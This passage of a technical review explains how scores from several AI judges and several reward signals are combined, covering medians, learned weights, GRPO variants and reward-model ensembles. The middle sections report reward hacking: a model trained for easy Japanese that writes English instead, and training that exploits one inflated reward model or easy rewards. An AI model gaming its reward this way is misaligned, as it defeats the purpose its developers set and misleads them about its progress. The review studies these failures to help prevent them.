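If each judge's scores are treated as a point, the *geometric median* is the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. Each judge in effect pulls the result towards its own point with the same strength, however far away that point is. The calculation starts from the mean, weights each judge by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, averages again, and repeats until the result settles. In the example, the final weights are 61% for Judge 1, 33% for Judge 2 and 6% for Judge 3. When all three judges work, Judge 2's scores differ most from the others', so it gets 19%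 and the other two get 40% each.

The geometric median gives less weight to any judge that differs from the rest, whether or not that judge is right. Because it measures distance across all the criteria at once, a judge with an unusual score on one criterion loses influence on the others too. This helps if the judge is malfunctioning, but it is a drawback if the judge was the only one to spot a safety problem and was also the best judge of accuracy. The result also depends on the scale used for each criterion. If a developer doubles the number of points for clarity, the combined score for accuracy can change, which can't happen when taking the median of each criterion separately.

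The *breakdown point* of a rule is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of *N* judges it is 1/*N*, since one judge is enough. For both kinds of median it is two judges out of three, or three out of five, so a panel of three can withstand one failure but not two. A trimmed mean that drops *k* scores from each end can withstand *k* failures. Even under a rule with a high breakdown point, a failed judge can shift the result. In the example, Judge 3's zeros moved the median by a point on each criterion, though they could not have moved it if the other two judges had agreed exactly.

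### How much damage a failed judge can do

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, study this problem with a standard model from statistics, Huber's contamination model. On each case, judge *i* works properly with probability 1 − *α*ᵢ and gives scores that are right on average. With probability *α*ᵢ it fails, and its scores can then be anything at all. If *y* is the right score and *μ*ᵢ is the average score that judge *i* gives when it fails, the average error of the mean is

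(1/*N*) Σ *α*ᵢ (*μ*ᵢ − *y*).

If each of three judges fails and returns a zero on 10% of cases, and otherwise gives the correct score of 3, their mean score is 0.3 too low on average. Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't reduce this error, because they would fail just as often.

Acharya and colleagues use the formula to prove that this error has no upper limit. For any size *B*, the average error is exactly *B* if one judge's failed scores lie *NB*/*α*ᵢ from the truth. With a larger panel, those scores only have to be further from the truth to produce the same error. The proof assumes the software accepts scores of any size, which their model allows even though the rubric has a fixed scale.

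The next experiment examined real failures from 13 open-weight judges, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 contains trained people's ratings of answers, from 0 to 4 on five criteria. HelpSteer 3 contains people's preferences between two answers, and UltraFeedback contains ratings by GPT-4. On average, the software could not read 0.6% of the judges' outputs on HelpSteer 2, 3.4% on HelpSteer 3 and none on UltraFeedback.

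The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of 100 cases sampled from HelpSteer 3. It accounts for about three quarters of the 13 judges' failures there, so the other twelve failed on fewer than 1% of cases on average. Small size doesn't fully explain the failures, because Acharya and colleagues also ran three Claude models on this benchmark, and the averages they report imply that these failed on about 17% of cases.

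Failures this rare provide little evidence about which rule is best, so Acharya and colleagues created more of them by randomly replacing individual judges' scores in panels of three, at rates of up to 50%. For HelpSteer 2, the table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight.

| What replaced the judge's scores | Share replaced | Mean | Geometric median |
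|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, or a mirror image of the right scores | up to 50% | within 0.3 of the geometric median | – |
| The lowest or highest score at random on each criterion | 30% | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| The right score plus 10 and very large random errors | 40% | 4,951 | 9.2 |

In the abstract listed by ICML, Acharya and colleagues report that their method cuts the error by "one to three orders of magnitude" on the last two kinds of failure. The full paper supports this for out-of-range scores, but the improvement for random extremes is 19%.

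The large ratio also disappears once the software checks that scores are on the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, one failed judge out of three can move the mean by at most 4/3 of a point, so an error in the thousands is impossible. The geometric median's error of 9.2 is also poor, because a system that gave every answer a 2 would never be off by more than 2 points on any criterion. It does badly because a panel of three can tolerate only one failure, and when each judge fails on 40% of cases, two or three fail together on 35% of cases. Nothing like the failed judges' scores occurred naturally, as the judges' actual scores on HelpSteer 2 ranged from −1 to 4.

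A range check is therefore the first thing to add, and the choice of average matters for wrong scores that pass the check. The gains there are modest, but a shift of 4/3 of a point is a third of the scale, which can easily change which of two similar answers wins. Taking the ordinary median of each criterion separately did about as well as the geometric median against out-of-range scores, but worse against random extremes.

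Acharya and colleagues also replaced 30% of the scores from both a panel of three small judges and a single large judge, Mistral-Large-3, with random extremes. The panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, had an error of 1.18, compared with 1.55 for the 675-billion-parameter Mistral-Large-3, which had no other judges to correct it. On HelpSteer 2, the software failed to read at most 2.4% of any judge's outputs. Acharya and colleagues didn't measure how often judges produce random extremes without this replacement, so the comparison doesn't show that the small panel would have a lower error in normal use.

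When no scores were replaced, the geometric median's error was typically about 0.9% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. Acharya and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced scores with the right scores plus random noise that averaged zero. The mean then did slightly better than both medians, as theory predicts. All three rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, so the noisy replacements must have been closer to the truth than the judges' own scores. The control confirms that the mean is a good rule for this kind of noise, but it doesn't show how much of real judges' error is like this.

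Some judges clearly lean in one direction. On UltraFeedback, the Claude models scored answers too low on every criterion, by 0.5 to 0.8 points for truthfulness, and several small models scored them too high by similar amounts. Acharya and colleagues give this as another reason to avoid the mean, but such leanings can also favor the mean. If three judges are off by −0.6, +0.5 and +0.6, the mean is off by only 0.17 because the errors partly cancel, while the median is off by 0.5. The median protects against rare, large errors much better than against steady leanings, and if most of the panel leans one way, so does the median.

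### What the median discards

The median's protection comes from ignoring how far the highest and lowest scores are from the middle one, which discards information when all the judges are working. If two of three judges give an answer 4 out of 4, the median is 4 whatever the third judge gives. The third judge may have given a 0 because it found an invented quotation, or a 3 because it found a minor flaw. With a pass mark of 3, the answer passes in both cases. Under the mean, the answer with the minor flaw passes with 3.67, and the one with the invented quotation fails with 2.67.

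This happens more often on coarse scales, because judges with only a few possible scores often give the same one. Two judges that make the same mistakes then determine the combined score together, much like a bloc in a majority vote.

The median also removes less noise than the mean. If three judges make independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the median's typical error is about 16% larger than the mean's. The gap is smaller for real judges because they share some errors, which neither the mean nor the median can remove. If half of the variance in each judge's error is common to all three, the gap falls to about 4%.

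Zhang and colleagues made the largest comparison of means and medians on real judge scores, using their benchmark of legal consultations. They calculated the difference between the median and the mean for 168,383 sets of three scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.066 for whether a memo dealt with the legal points that experts had listed, and 0.061 for whether the model had asked the client the right questions. These two measures rely most on professional judgement about the particular case. On the other measures, the average difference was between 0.035 and 0.040. The largest difference in any set was a third of a point, the maximum possible for three scores on this scale.

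Zhang and colleagues chose the median because it works like a majority vote when one judge is unusually strict or lenient. They also compared the panel's verdicts on 422 rubric items with those of legal experts, and the panel matched the experts' majority on 95.5% of them. This is good evidence that the judges are accurate, but it is less informative about the choice between median and mean, because the comparison used yes-or-no verdicts on single items, whereas the benchmark takes the median of the judges' overall rates. As with the rubrics discussed earlier, the result can depend on whether the verdicts are combined before or after the rates are calculated. If three judges each reject a different one of three items, the median rate is 0.67, but taking the majority verdict on each item first gives a rate of 1.

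Eight of the 26 models on the leaderboard, including the top five, get the mean of two scores because one judge is recused. The other 18 get the median of three. Suppose the three judges would give a model 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The median is 0.5, but the model gets 0.4 if the judge with the highest score is recused and 0.55 if the judge with the lowest score is.

It is hard to tell whether this affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 rank fifth, sixth and seventh in legal reasoning, with scores of 0.440, 0.435 and 0.433. Each Claude model has two judges, while the Qwen model has three. Switching from median to mean changes a single legal reasoning score by 0.038 on average, many times the gaps between these models, but such changes can cancel out over hundreds of consultations. The top model, GPT-5.5, leads the best model with a full panel by 0.127, which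 a change of rule is much less likely to explain. Letting a company's judge score that company's own models would avoid the switch but bring back the risk of favouritism. A designer could instead add a fourth judge as a substitute, so that every model gets a median of three.

### Weights learned from human scores

A designer who has human scores for some cases can train a program on them to set each judge's weight. The weights can be the same for every case or vary by case. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that varies the weights by case, using six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters each.

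Their method starts from the probability that each judge assigns to every possible score. A judge that is torn between 1 and 3 and a judge that is certain of 2 both have an average of 2, but only the second is evidence that the right score is 2. A small neural network turns each judge's probabilities into a weight for the case at hand, and the weights add up to 1. The method then combines the judges with a weighted geometric mean. If judge *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and gives score *s* the probability *p*ⱼ(*s*), the combined probability of *s* is proportional to the product over all judges of

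*p*ⱼ(*s*) raised to the power *w*ⱼ / *T*,

where *T* controls how sharply the result favours the leading scores. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.7. The final score is the average under these combined probabilities.

Multiplying probabilities gives very confident judges extra influence. Suppose three judges with equal weights choose between a score of 2 and a score of 4. Two of them give the 4 a probability of 80%, and the third gives it 0.1%. Ordinary averaging gives the 4 a probability of 53%. The geometric mean, with *T* set to 1 for simplicity, gives it only 20%, so the third judge overrules the other two. Liu and colleagues derive the general condition under which one judge can overrule the others, and point out that a judge must be much more extreme to do so under ordinary averaging.

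The learned weights can concentrate the decision in one judge. On translations scored from 1 to 10, Gemma-2-9B had an average weight of 53% and the highest weight of the six judges in 69.5% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B had an average weight of 0.000, which makes it a dummy in practice. In some cases, one judge had 98% or 100% of the weight. In one of these, people had given a chatbot answer the top score. Gemma-3-12B scored it 0.90 out of 1, and the other judges scored it between 0.50 and 0.57. The network gave Gemma-3-12B a weight of 98%, and the final score was 0.90.

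Even the learned weight can be a poor guide to influence. On a dialogue that people had scored 0.33, Gemma-3-12B gave the top score of 1 with near certainty, while the other five judges gave between 0.34 and 0.51. Its weight was only 31%, and a weighted average of the six scores would have been 0.59. The geometric mean returned 0.90. (Liu and colleagues picked both examples because the learned weights made an unusually large difference, for better or worse.)

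### Training data as a source of authority

The network learns these weights by fitting human scores, so the people who gave those scores, and whoever chose which scores to train on, influence which judge decides later cases. If the raters were swayed by length, the network would learn to give more weight to judges that are also swayed by length. A developer could shift weight from one judge to another by changing the training data, without changing the judges or the code that combines their scores.

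The network takes as input each judge's probabilities and a few summaries of them, such as how confident the judge is, but not the answer being assessed. It applies the same function to every judge, so two judges with identical probabilities get the same weight, even if one has a much better record. The network learns which patterns of probabilities tended to go with accurate scores in the training data. An update that makes a judge more confident can therefore change its weight immediately, whether or not the judge has become more accurate.

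The mix of tasks in the training data matters for the same reason. Of the human scores that Liu and colleagues assembled, 57% are for translations, 40% are for the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and the remaining 3% are for summaries, dialogues and reasoning. A network trained on all these scores without rebalancing would learn mostly from the first two tasks and apply what it learned to the others.

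Whether learned weights improve accuracy depends heavily on what they are compared with. Liu and colleagues measured how closely the final scores' ranking of answers matched people's, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation. Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, their learned-weight method averaged 0.383. Equal weights averaged 0.304, while the best single judge on each combination and fixed weights that allow for judges' overlapping errors both averaged 0.341. The gain over equal weights is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two gains could be.

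The six combinations that they added after settling the design are a cleaner test. The reported differences for these six show that, on average, the learned weights beat the best single judge by 0.035 but were 0.004 behind the fixed weights. Fixed weights also did better on the test portions of eight of the original combinations, scoring 0.337 compared with 0.298 for the learned weights in one analysis and 0.315 in another. These results are good evidence for using human scores to set weights, but there is hardly any evidence that changing the weights from case to case helps further. Part of the reason may be that the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, which leaves little for any weighting to correct.

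The network can also fail to identify the best component. Liu and colleagues added COMET, a program built to assess translations, to a panel of three judges. COMET alone scored 0.433, far above any of the judges. The enlarged panel scored 0.393 with equal weights but 0.162 with learned weights, less than the 0.247 that the three judges had achieved without COMET. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because COMET's probabilities were too different from those of the language models.

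They therefore recommend using separate labelled cases to choose the rule. For each of the eight combinations with test portions, they used the labelled cases to compare four options: one judge, fixed weights, a smaller panel with fixed weights, and the full method. Using whichever option did best on those cases averaged 0.373 on the test portions. This was better than using any one option throughout and close to the 0.379 they would have achieved by choosing the best option every time.

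## Combining several reward signals in training

A reward mixture scores answers from a model that is changing in response to those scores, whereas a judge panel scores answers that already exist. Any easy way to raise the combined reward therefore becomes more common as training goes on. When a model raises its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, this is called *reward hacking*. The aggregation rule partly determines how easily this happens.

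In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, one or more reward functions score them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Many developers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and adds up the rewards of each response to get a total *R*. It then standardises the totals within the group:

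*A* = (*R* − group mean of *R*) / group standard deviation of *R*.

The result, *A*, is the response's *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger the further *A* is from zero. A response therefore only has to beat the model's other attempts at the same prompt to become more likely.

### Four responses to one prompt

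Suppose a model writes four responses, and the reward gives correctness and style equal weights. The first two responses are correct, and the last two are wrong but have better style.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Style | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum, then standardise (GRPO) | −1.30 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 1.30 |
| Same, with correctness doubled | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
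| Standardise each reward, then sum | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 0.26 |
| Same, with standardised correctness doubled | 0.74 | 1.37 | −1.37 | −0.74 |
| Standardise each reward, then take the minimum | −1.26 | −0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Count style only if correct, then GRPO | 0.47 | 1.41 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

GRPO encourages both wrong responses because style scores vary by 8 points and correctness scores by only 1. Style accounts for 117% of the variance in the total, and correctness for −17%. Doubling the weight on correctness changes the totals from 3, 5, 8 and 10 to 4, 6, 8 and 10, without changing their order. The weight would have to exceed 6 for a correct response to rank first, and 8 for both correct responses to rank above both wrong ones.

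Standardising each reward first turns correctness into 1, 1, −1, −1 and style into −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26. The second response now leads, but the fourth, which is wrong, still has a positive advantage, and the first, which is correct, has a negative one. Doubling correctness after standardising puts both correct responses ahead. Doubling it before standardising would have no effect, because 2, 2, 0, 0 also becomes 1, 1, −1, −1.

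The minimum also depends on the scale. With the raw scores it is 1, 1, 0, 0, which is the same as the correctness reward, so style has no influence. After standardising, the first response ranks last despite being correct, because its style is the worst in the group. In the last row of the table, style can only separate correct responses from each other.

### When one reward varies more than the others

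*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO standardises the rewards before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

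In a translation test, one reward measured accuracy and another measured readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO to write easy Japanese learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese, and one of its English outputs scored 0.99 out of 1 for readability. For translation into Chinese, GRPO raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model's Chinese translations to the original model's in 33.2% of cases, compared with 71.7% for the MO-GRPO model's.

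Repairing the reward worked about as well as changing the combining rule. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of such output fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%. Standardising limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix it. They also tested standardising on Japanese with a fixed mean and spread for each reward, taken from an earlier year's data. This did nearly as well as standardising group by group, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than the exact method.

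Giving rewards equal influence can also leave a model almost unchanged by training. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a preference reward that tends to favour long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO, which gives the rewards equal influence, finished at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where it began. The researchers regard this as the right outcome when both rewards matter, but it would not help a developer who cared mainly about preference.

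*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same standardisation and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts. The researchers were mainly concerned about lost information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two responses, one of which earns neither reward. Under GRPO, the other response gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation of the total removes the difference. When each reward is standardised separately, earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one.

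One experiment trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and one for the correct format. GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format, and GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%. A variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. On competition mathematics, with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.8% of AIME problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

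### Changing the step size without changing the winner

Two of the newer methods order the responses exactly as GRPO does, even though they sound as if they rebalance the rewards.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. The square of that number, the total variance, is the sum of the individual rewards' variances and covariances. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), four responses have three rewards each. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and the third is on a larger scale and only weakly related to them. The third reward's variance is 14.17, which is 91% of the total variance of 15.55. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which doesn't depend on scale.

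CorrGRPO changes the size of the advantages but not their order, because its normalising term is a single number for the whole group. In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so all four advantages become 1.7 times as large, and the third reward still supplies 93% of the variance in the total. The 91% does not measure how far the third reward decides which response wins, and CorrGRPO does not correct that influence. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that, for each prompt, the reward-driven update keeps its direction and changes only in size.

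The size still matters because it determines how much each prompt counts in the batch. CorrGRPO takes larger steps when rewards conflict, since negative correlations shrink the divisor. In the group of four responses above, correctness and style have a correlation of −0.95, so the divisor falls from 2.69 to 0.32 and training pushes about eight times as hard towards the two wrong responses.

Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters on seven rewards, such as whether a program compiles and whether it passes every test. The model solved an average of 47.3% of problems across four test sets after training with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, CorrGRPO's gain over GRPO was only 0.8 points. These rewards mostly rise and fall together, because a program has to compile before it can pass a test, so the runs provide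 little evidence about cases in which a large reward opposes a more important one.

The other method is *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026). It standardises each reward and then weights it by its standard deviation in the group. The weighting cancels the standardisation, leaving GRPO's sum of raw rewards with a different divisor. The four responses above get −0.96, −0.41, 0.41 and 0.96.

A change in step size can apparently determine whether a run succeeds, though. Jiang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to give accurate, short answers in mathematics. Summing the raw rewards gave 39.0% accuracy on average, standardising them separately gave 38.8%, and DVAO gave 42.2%. GDPO, which differs from separate standardising only in rescaling across the batch, gave 13.4%, about half the untrained model's 25.8%. Liu and colleagues had found that the same rescaling made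 training more stable. The rescaling can't change which response to a prompt ranks highest, so the collapse must come from the size of the updates or another detail of the set-up.

### Where standardising falls short

When every response in a group gets the same score for a reward, the standardised scores are all zero and that reward has no effect. If all four responses are correct, the style reward alone determines which of them the model learns from. That is reasonable for a single group, but it provides almost no protection against rare failures. If 1% of responses break a safety rule and each group has 16 responses, about 85% of groups contain no violation, and the safety reward has no effect in those groups.

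When a response violates a constraint, its scores on the other rewards can outweigh the violation. If only one of 16 responses commits a violation, it gets a standardised score of −3.87 for that constraint. But if it is also one standard deviation above average on each of four other rewards, its total is +0.13, and training makes it more likely. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call this *constraint neglect* in *RVPO*.

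Standardising amplifies noise when a reward's scores are nearly equal. Suppose the style scores in the example had been 7.98, 7.99, 8.01 and 8.02. Standardising them gives the same values as standardising 2, 4, 8 and 10, so differences of a few hundredths of a point would again put a wrong response ahead of a correct one. The raw sum would have ranked the correct responses first, giving them 8.98 and 8.99 and the wrong ones 8.01 and 8.02. When a model has stopped improving on a reward, its scores are often all near the top of the scale and differ mostly by chance.

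Standardising can also cancel out the weights given to different criteria. Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, with 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria for each. Each criterion had a weight, such as 1.0 if it was essential and 0.3 if it was optional, and the standard set-up multiplied the scores by these weights before standardising. Scores of 0 and 0.3 standardise to the same values as 0 and 1, so the optional criteria influenced training as much as the essential ones. In a single run that applied the weights after standardising, GDPO's final score on a medical benchmark was 0.213, compared with 0.026 under the standard set-up.

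Even weights correctly applied after standardising can have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues applied weights this way, and reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. A model can earn the full length reward on every prompt just by writing less, so training still favours short answers when the weight is halved.

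### Making one reward depend on another

Liu and colleagues had more success with a length reward that counts only if the answer is correct. The table shows results on AIME problems for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

| | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
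| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The length reward now counts only when the answer is correct, so a short wrong answer earns nothing. Both methods solved more problems than they did with the ordinary length reward, but they also produced more overlong answers. Under this rule, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as one would expect.

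A gate of this kind suits a requirement that must be met for the other rewards to make sense. In *Decomposer*, Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used one with GDPO to train a model that turns recorded notes into readable music programs. One reward measures whether the program reproduces the notes, and the other whether a person could easily read and edit it. If the program fails to run, both rewards become a fixed penalty. A larger penalty increases the standard deviation, so differences in quality among working programs have less effect on training. Suppose three programs score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and a fourth fails. The standardised gap between the best and worst working programs is less than half as large with a penalty of 1 as with a penalty of 0.1.

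### Between the mean and the minimum

RVPO takes a different approach to constraint neglect. It standardises each reward, as GDPO does, and replaces the mean with a soft minimum. If a response has standardised rewards *Z*₁ to *Z*ₘ, its advantage before a final rescaling is

*A* = −(1/*k*) × ln( average of *e*^(−*kZ*ⱼ) over the *m* rewards ).

As *k* approaches zero, this becomes the mean, and as *k* grows, it approaches the minimum. When *k* is small, it is roughly the mean minus *k*/2 times the variance of the response's rewards, so uneven rewards lower the score. Reward *j* has a weight proportional to *e*^(−*kZ*ⱼ), so the response's weakest reward has the most weight. The first of the four responses is correct but has the worst style, and its style reward has 76% of the weight at *k* = 0.5 and 99% at *k* = 2.

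Montero and colleagues raised *k* from 0.5 to 2 during training. They tested Qwen models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with grading criteria, and averaged the results of five runs for each method. The table shows results for the best version saved during each run and for the final version.

| | 7B, best | 7B, end | 14B, best | 14B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of standardised rewards (GDPO) | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
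| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Minimum | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Weighted sum of raw scores | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |

Most methods reached a fair score and then lost much of it, though the soft minimum lost less than most. Under GDPO, the 7B model's best version scored 43.1% for communication and 12.3% for completeness, consistent with training raising the easy scores and letting them make up for the hard one. Asking the judge for one overall score, with no explicit rule for combining criteria (last row), gave the best final result at 7B, ahead of the soft minimum. Final scores also varied a lot between runs of the same method. On a tool-calling test with only two rewards, all the methods reached similar accuracy.

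The minimum can give too much weight to an unreliable reward. Montero and colleagues randomly flipped half of the scores for a criterion on which the model was weak. The criterion's share of the weight rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share under the minimum, and from 1.01 to 1.19 times under the soft minimum. Neither rule can distinguish a criterion that the model fails from one with an unreliable judge, because both produce low scores. The extra weight did no measurable harm to the HealthBench score in this test, but the errors were random, and a model can't learn to exploit random errors as it could a judge's consistent ones.

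### Influence that moves during training

A reward's influence can change over a run even when its weight is fixed, because the spread of its scores changes as the model learns. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length reward rose to nearly its full value within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Under GRPO, the longest answers started growing again after about 400 steps, although the average length reward was still close to perfect.

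Some methods change the weights deliberately. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes a method that learns them during training. In one experiment, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The weight on accuracy kept growing because accuracy took longer to learn.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use an explicit formula. If a reward's average over the current batch is a fraction *s* of the way from its lowest possible value to its highest, its standardised score gets the weight

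*w* × (1 − *s*)^γ,

where *w* is the nominal weight and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that, over the batch that contains the four responses, correctness averages 0.5 out of 1 and style 8 out of 10. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.2, and the advantages before the final rescaling are 0.25, 0.37, −0.37 and −0.25. Both correct responses now have positive advantages. Wang and colleagues derive the exact point at which a response's advantage changes sign. For the first and fourth responses here, it is at γ = 0.26.

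They compared the method with several others on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with rewards for correctness and short answers.

| | Accuracy, average of four tests | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW, weights based on relative spread | 47.4% | 855 |
| Wang and colleagues, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

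The new method kept the model's accuracy while cutting the length of its answers by more than half. Its lead over SAW is small, given that each method had only two or three runs and results varied by about two points between runs. It is harder to compare with GDPO, which gives much shorter answers and so balances accuracy and length differently. DVAO is behind GDPO here but far ahead of it in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. Each of these papers reports good results for its own method, and the other methods rank differently depending on the model and set-up, so one table isn't enough for a developer to choose a method.

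When a weight depends on the rewards, faulty rewards can also distort the weight. If an error sets some length scores to zero, the average falls, and the formula treats length as a skill that the model has yet to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this by zeroing about 30% of the length rewards for a smaller model. Correctness fell by 2.1 to 2.7 percentage points under their method, 2.3 under SAW, 5.9 under GDPO and 10.2 under DVAO. The drop under DVAO erased nearly all the gains from training. Each figure comes from a single run. The results don't show that adaptive weights are safer in general, because DVAO's weights also adapt to the rewards and it lost more than GDPO, whose weights are fixed.

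### Several reward models for the same quality

The rewards discussed so far measure different things. Developers also combine several *reward models*, which learn from people's choices to predict which response a person would prefer. The models in such an ensemble all estimate the same quality, and developers hope that some will correct for others' mistakes.

Suppose a system takes the mean of five reward models' scores. A real improvement that raises every score by 1 point raises the mean by 1. A meaningless phrase that wrongly raises just one model's score by 10 points raises the mean by 2, so training will favour the phrase. The more a reward model's score can be inflated this way, the more that model shapes the behaviour of the model being trained. Training also searches for such weaknesses far more persistently than ordinary use does. A mean is therefore much riskier in training than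 in a judge panel, where an occasional wild score affects only one case.

Under the minimum, whichever member gives the lowest score decides the result, so the phrase gains nothing as long as a different member gives that score. A good response that one member underrates by 10 points loses up to 10 points under the minimum, compared with 2 under the mean. If one member scores everything 3 points lower than the rest, and the members otherwise rarely differ by that much, it decides the result nearly every time and is dictator-like.

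Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made the early case for cautious rules. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. They compared the mean of the five scores with two cautious alternatives, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the scores. In some experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the training data to imitate disagreement among human raters.

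When Coste and colleagues used these noisy reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, all three rules gave results up to about 75% better than a single reward model did. As they searched more responses, true quality eventually began to fall under the mean but not under the two more cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced this decline on their own, but they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and that penalty made the final model noticeably worse.

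Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more guarded conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models, each with a different random seed, and built reward models on each. These reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two built on different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles whose members were built on different pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model.

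Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. They also point out that training on pairs of responses fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so all of a reward model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by an arbitrary constant. These constants cancel out when a system compares means but not when it compares minimums, where a member could determine the result just because its constant is low. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore changed the training so that each pair's scores add up to roughly zero. Standardising each member's scores across a group of responses to the same prompt would also remove the constants. The minimum would then come from the member that scores a response lowest relative to its own scores for the group.

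The ensembles still failed wherever all the members made the same mistake. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. If all five members overrate long answers by 2 points, the mean, median and minimum all rise by 2, and the variance between members doesn't change.

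Later work has done more to explain this limit than to overcome it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, training on its mean approaches the result of training on the members' shared average reward. That average is the true reward if the members' errors are unbiased, but if they share a bias, a larger ensemble only leads the model more reliably to the biased target. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all limits or approximations of one expression, obtained by treating the reward as a probability distribution instead of a single number. The choice among them therefore determines how heavily to penalise disagreement, much as *k* does in RVPO.

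*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still uses the minimum, taking the lowest of the rewards implied by several models in a method that trains directly on preference pairs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) accepts that cautious rules can substantially reduce the problem, particularly when labels are noisy, but that some failures are common to every member. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an ensemble's disagreement to decide which responses people should label next, and did no better than choosing at random. Disagreement between similar reward models may therefore be an unreliable sign of error.

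## Agents that discuss and then vote

Agents that vote on an answer usually discuss it first. Each agent proposes an answer, reads the others' messages, may revise its answer, and then votes. An agent can therefore influence the result through its own vote and by changing how the others vote.

### One set of ballots under five rules

Suppose nine agents have finished discussing three candidate answers, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, four rank them X, Z, Y, three rank them Y, Z, X, and two rank them Z, Y, X.

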